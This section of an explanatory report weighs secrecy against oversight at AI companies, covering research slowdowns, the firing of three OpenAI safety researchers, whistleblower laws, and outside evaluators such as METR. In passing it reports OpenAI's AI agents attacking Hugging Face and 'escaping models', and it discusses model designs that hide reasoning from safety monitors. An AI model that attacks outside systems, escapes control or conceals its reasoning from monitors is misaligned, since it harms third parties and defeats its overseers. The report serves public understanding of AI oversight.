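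Famous leaks are a biased sample because nobody hears about the secrets that governments kept. The F-117 stealth aircraft is a partial exception. Lockheed, a private contractor, first flew it in 1981, and the government did not admit it existed until 1988. Foreign spies may have known more than the public did, but the case suggests that a private company under government rules can keep a large technical project hidden for years.

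Vetting files also need protection. In a breach discovered in 2015, hackers stole records on about 22 million people from the US government's personnel agency, most of them from clearance investigations. The files described people's debts, relatives and foreign contacts, which a spy agency would want to know before approaching someone. A company that collects a Private SF-86 from every employee will hold similar files and will have to guard them as carefully as its weights.

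## What tighter secrecy costs in research and oversight

Strict security slows research, and it can also keep a company's staff from warning outsiders about danger. The slowdown was highly controversial among the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted. They generally did not deny the need for strong security or the disruption it would cause, but they disagreed about whether the protection is worth the disruption at a particular company.

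The dispute is mostly about the top two levels. ISL1 and ISL2 interfere little with daily work, and defense contractors already operate under rules much like ISL3.

### How much secrecy slows research

Compartments do the most harm when progress depends on combining ideas. In the earlier example of a company with ten secrets and no researcher who knows two of them, the secrets form 45 pairs, and no researcher can see how the two secrets in any pair interact. No one could notice, for instance, that a new way of ordering the training data works badly with a new optimizer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ISL5 ban on belonging to several top compartments particularly hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine findings from different areas.

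The best-known evidence on how secrecy affects research speed is an anecdote from Los Alamos. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), the physicist Richard Feynman describes a group of young Army recruits who ran calculating machines there without knowing what the numbers were for. They had finished three problems in nine months when Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission for Feynman to tell them. After the talk, they finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. They also invented better procedures and worked nights without supervision.

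Secrecy probably accounts for only part of that difference. Feynman had just taken over the group, which was also learning to run several problems through the machines at once. The recruits started out knowing far less than a researcher in an AI company's compartment, who would at least know the purpose of her own project. And spies stole the bomb's design from the laboratory where people talked most freely.

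Feynman also recalled that secrecy made the work more dangerous. Workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, who like most of the staff were told little about the project, planned to handle enriched uranium solutions in ways that could have started a chain reaction. Army officers there knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a much smaller amount is dangerous in water. The plant changed its plans only after scientists from Los Alamos explained the physics.

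Comparable figures for modern classified laboratories are hard to find, and an AI company would have to measure the slowdown for itself, as Anthropic set out to do with its high-security prototype. Simple arithmetic shows why the answer matters. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival, and secrecy slows its research by 20 percent while the rival continues at the normal pace. The company loses a fifth of a month of its lead every month, so the rival catches up after

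6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 months.

If secrecy slows research by 5 percent, the lead lasts ten years. At 50 percent, it lasts one.

Whether the 20 percent slowdown is worthwhile depends on the chance of theft. Over the first year, the lead would shrink from 6 months to 3.6, for an average of 4.8. If the company instead kept its normal pace but ran a 20 percent risk that a spy would take everything at the start and keep the rival level all year, its expected lead would also be 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 months. Secrecy is therefore worthwhile over one year only if the risk of such a theft is above 20 percent, and over two years only if it is above 40 percent. This calculation favors secrecy by assuming that it works perfectly, but it counts only the company's lead over one rival. A government worried about weapons might accept a much larger slowdown to prevent a less likely theft.

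Strict rules may also drive away staff. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that isolated networks and similar measures could make it harder to hire people used to Silicon Valley's open culture. It adds that a company with weaker security might reach powerful AI first.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Measures that catch spies also catch whistleblowers. If a company bans unapproved contact with outsiders and hides identifying marks in its documents, it can trace an employee who warned a journalist as easily as one who sold a training recipe. Secrecy and oversight conflict most when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A person familiar with the companies' dealings called this a key sticking point between AI developers and outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in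 AI safety push*.

A model's architecture can be both a trade secret and a safety concern. Safety researchers look for signs of misbehavior in the reasoning that models write out. If a new design performed better while writing down less, rivals would want to copy it and safety researchers would want to warn people about it. On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used such a technique. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting confused, but the company started looking for a leak. Later that month, its security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI fired all three about a week later.

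OpenAI says its investigation found that the fired researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It had suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher who had proposed upload limits for data centers. Some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal. The company told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that there had been a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders described a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They added that OpenAI forgives good-faith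 mistakes and has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to reporters. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that the article had hurt their efforts to get companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was investigating a July attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni says he had permission to speak with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared. Wang says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting, failed to remove it when she asked, and then fired her for using it. She says she opened one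 sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. The accounts could both be partly true, since an employee can break a rule while doing legitimate safety work. OpenAI also had reason to fear spies. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company had been arrested weeks earlier. It adds that in April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, now a leading advocate of stricter secrecy, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

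The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up, whichever account is right. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Such rules would take little effort and also help security, because employees who know which channel to use have less reason to choose their own.

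### Whistleblower channels and outside evaluators

Whistleblower channels are meant to resolve the conflict between secrecy and oversight by letting employees reveal a secret to a few people who can act on it. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. California's SB 53 also protects employees who manage the most serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel as well.

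These laws would do little to help someone in Korbak's or Balesni's position. METR and Greenblatt are not government officials, and it is not generally illegal to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of leaving oversight to the companies.

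Officials also need the means to act on what they learn. SB 53 requires the largest developers to report regularly to the state on the risks of models they use internally. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, a single adviser reviews these reports, and the law sets no minimum standard for them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but lawmakers dropped that requirement after companies opposed it.

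Outside evaluators can also provide oversight, since they can study secrets without publishing them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need the company's approval to publish.

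Each evaluator could leak, but six people add little to the risk at a large company. In the earlier example of 1,000 researchers, six more people would raise the yearly risk of a leak from 63.2 to 63.5 percent. Evaluators can also compartmentalize information. At METR (2026), only the researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's answers, and they refer to the model by a codename, such as "playful-panda," even among themselves. New staff practice handling sensitive questions in mock interviews.

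Anthropic still does not give METR access to model architecture. METR's staff could measure how much of its reasoning a model writes down, but if a new design wrote down less, they could not inspect it to learn why, or whether the next version would write down even less.

Redactions can also leave readers with conclusions they cannot check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but argued that the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents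 used inside four companies might act against their developers' intentions. The difference is unsurprising because the October assessment asked what was speeding up Anthropic's research, and much of the answer consists of algorithmic secrets.

Access did allow METR to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

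OpenAI's program is more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and the company signed agreements with four groups in November. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of them seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee cannot use Apollo as a confidential channel. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may say when OpenAI refuses, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good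 Evaluators*. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such programs and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

### The case for sharing methods

Secrecy also keeps methods from smaller developers, who could use them to build better models, and from outside safety researchers, who could check them for flaws.

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar argument about open weights in a public letter, CBS News reports. They acknowledged that open models carry real risks but urged policymakers not to ban them. They argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that wider access lets more people find and fix flaws. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, safeguards on leading closed models blocked the company's attempts to reverse engineer the attack, so it investigated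 with open-weight models.

This argument is stronger for weights than for methods, since a hospital's security team can run an open model today but has no use for a training recipe. Commercial interests affect both sides of the debate. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, while Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, sells access to closed models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as to make them easier to develop.

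The main objection to sharing methods is that some of them lower the barrier to dangerous abilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast techniques that improve medical reasoning with techniques that make it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction. They are most concerned about post-training and inference methods, because these take few resources to use. Most methods are harder to classify because they improve all of a model's abilities at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that whether to share these is highly contested, and that the answer may change as AI improves.

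A company can publish a secret later but cannot take back one it has published. That favors delaying publication of any method whose effects are unclear, especially if rivals will probably rediscover it within months anyway. Defenders could also benefit from the delay. AI Frontiers suggests giving cybersecurity firms early access to unreleased models so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools.

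### Who ends up with the power

Strong secrecy could leave very few people in control of the most capable AI. AI Frontiers points out that a company whose model can do AI research has a reason to keep it for itself, since selling access would help competitors catch up. The company's lead might then grow with each generation of models while the public and legislators knew little about it. Government control could give one state the same power, with secrecy rules that also shut out elected representatives, as General Groves's did during the Manhattan Project.

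Compartments concentrate knowledge inside an organization too. Under ISL5, a researcher who suspected that her company was misusing its models would see only her own part of the work. The few executives who could see all of it would also be the people best placed to misuse the models.

Weak security is a poor remedy, because it gives the same power to whoever is best at stealing. AI Frontiers warns that if China stole a model that could automate AI research, its energy supply and willingness to build could shift the global balance of technology in its favor. A theft might end one company's monopoly, but a foreign intelligence service would not let outside evaluators such as METR inspect the stolen copy. A secret theft helps only the thief, while publication at least gives defenders and safety researchers the same information as everyone else.

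A company can protect its methods and still tell the public what its models can do, what has gone wrong with them and how well it guards them. OpenAI, for example, published its loss curve without the techniques behind it. This works less well when a model's design hides its reasoning. The company can disclose that the reasoning is hard to read, but outsiders have to see the design to judge whether the problem can be fixed.
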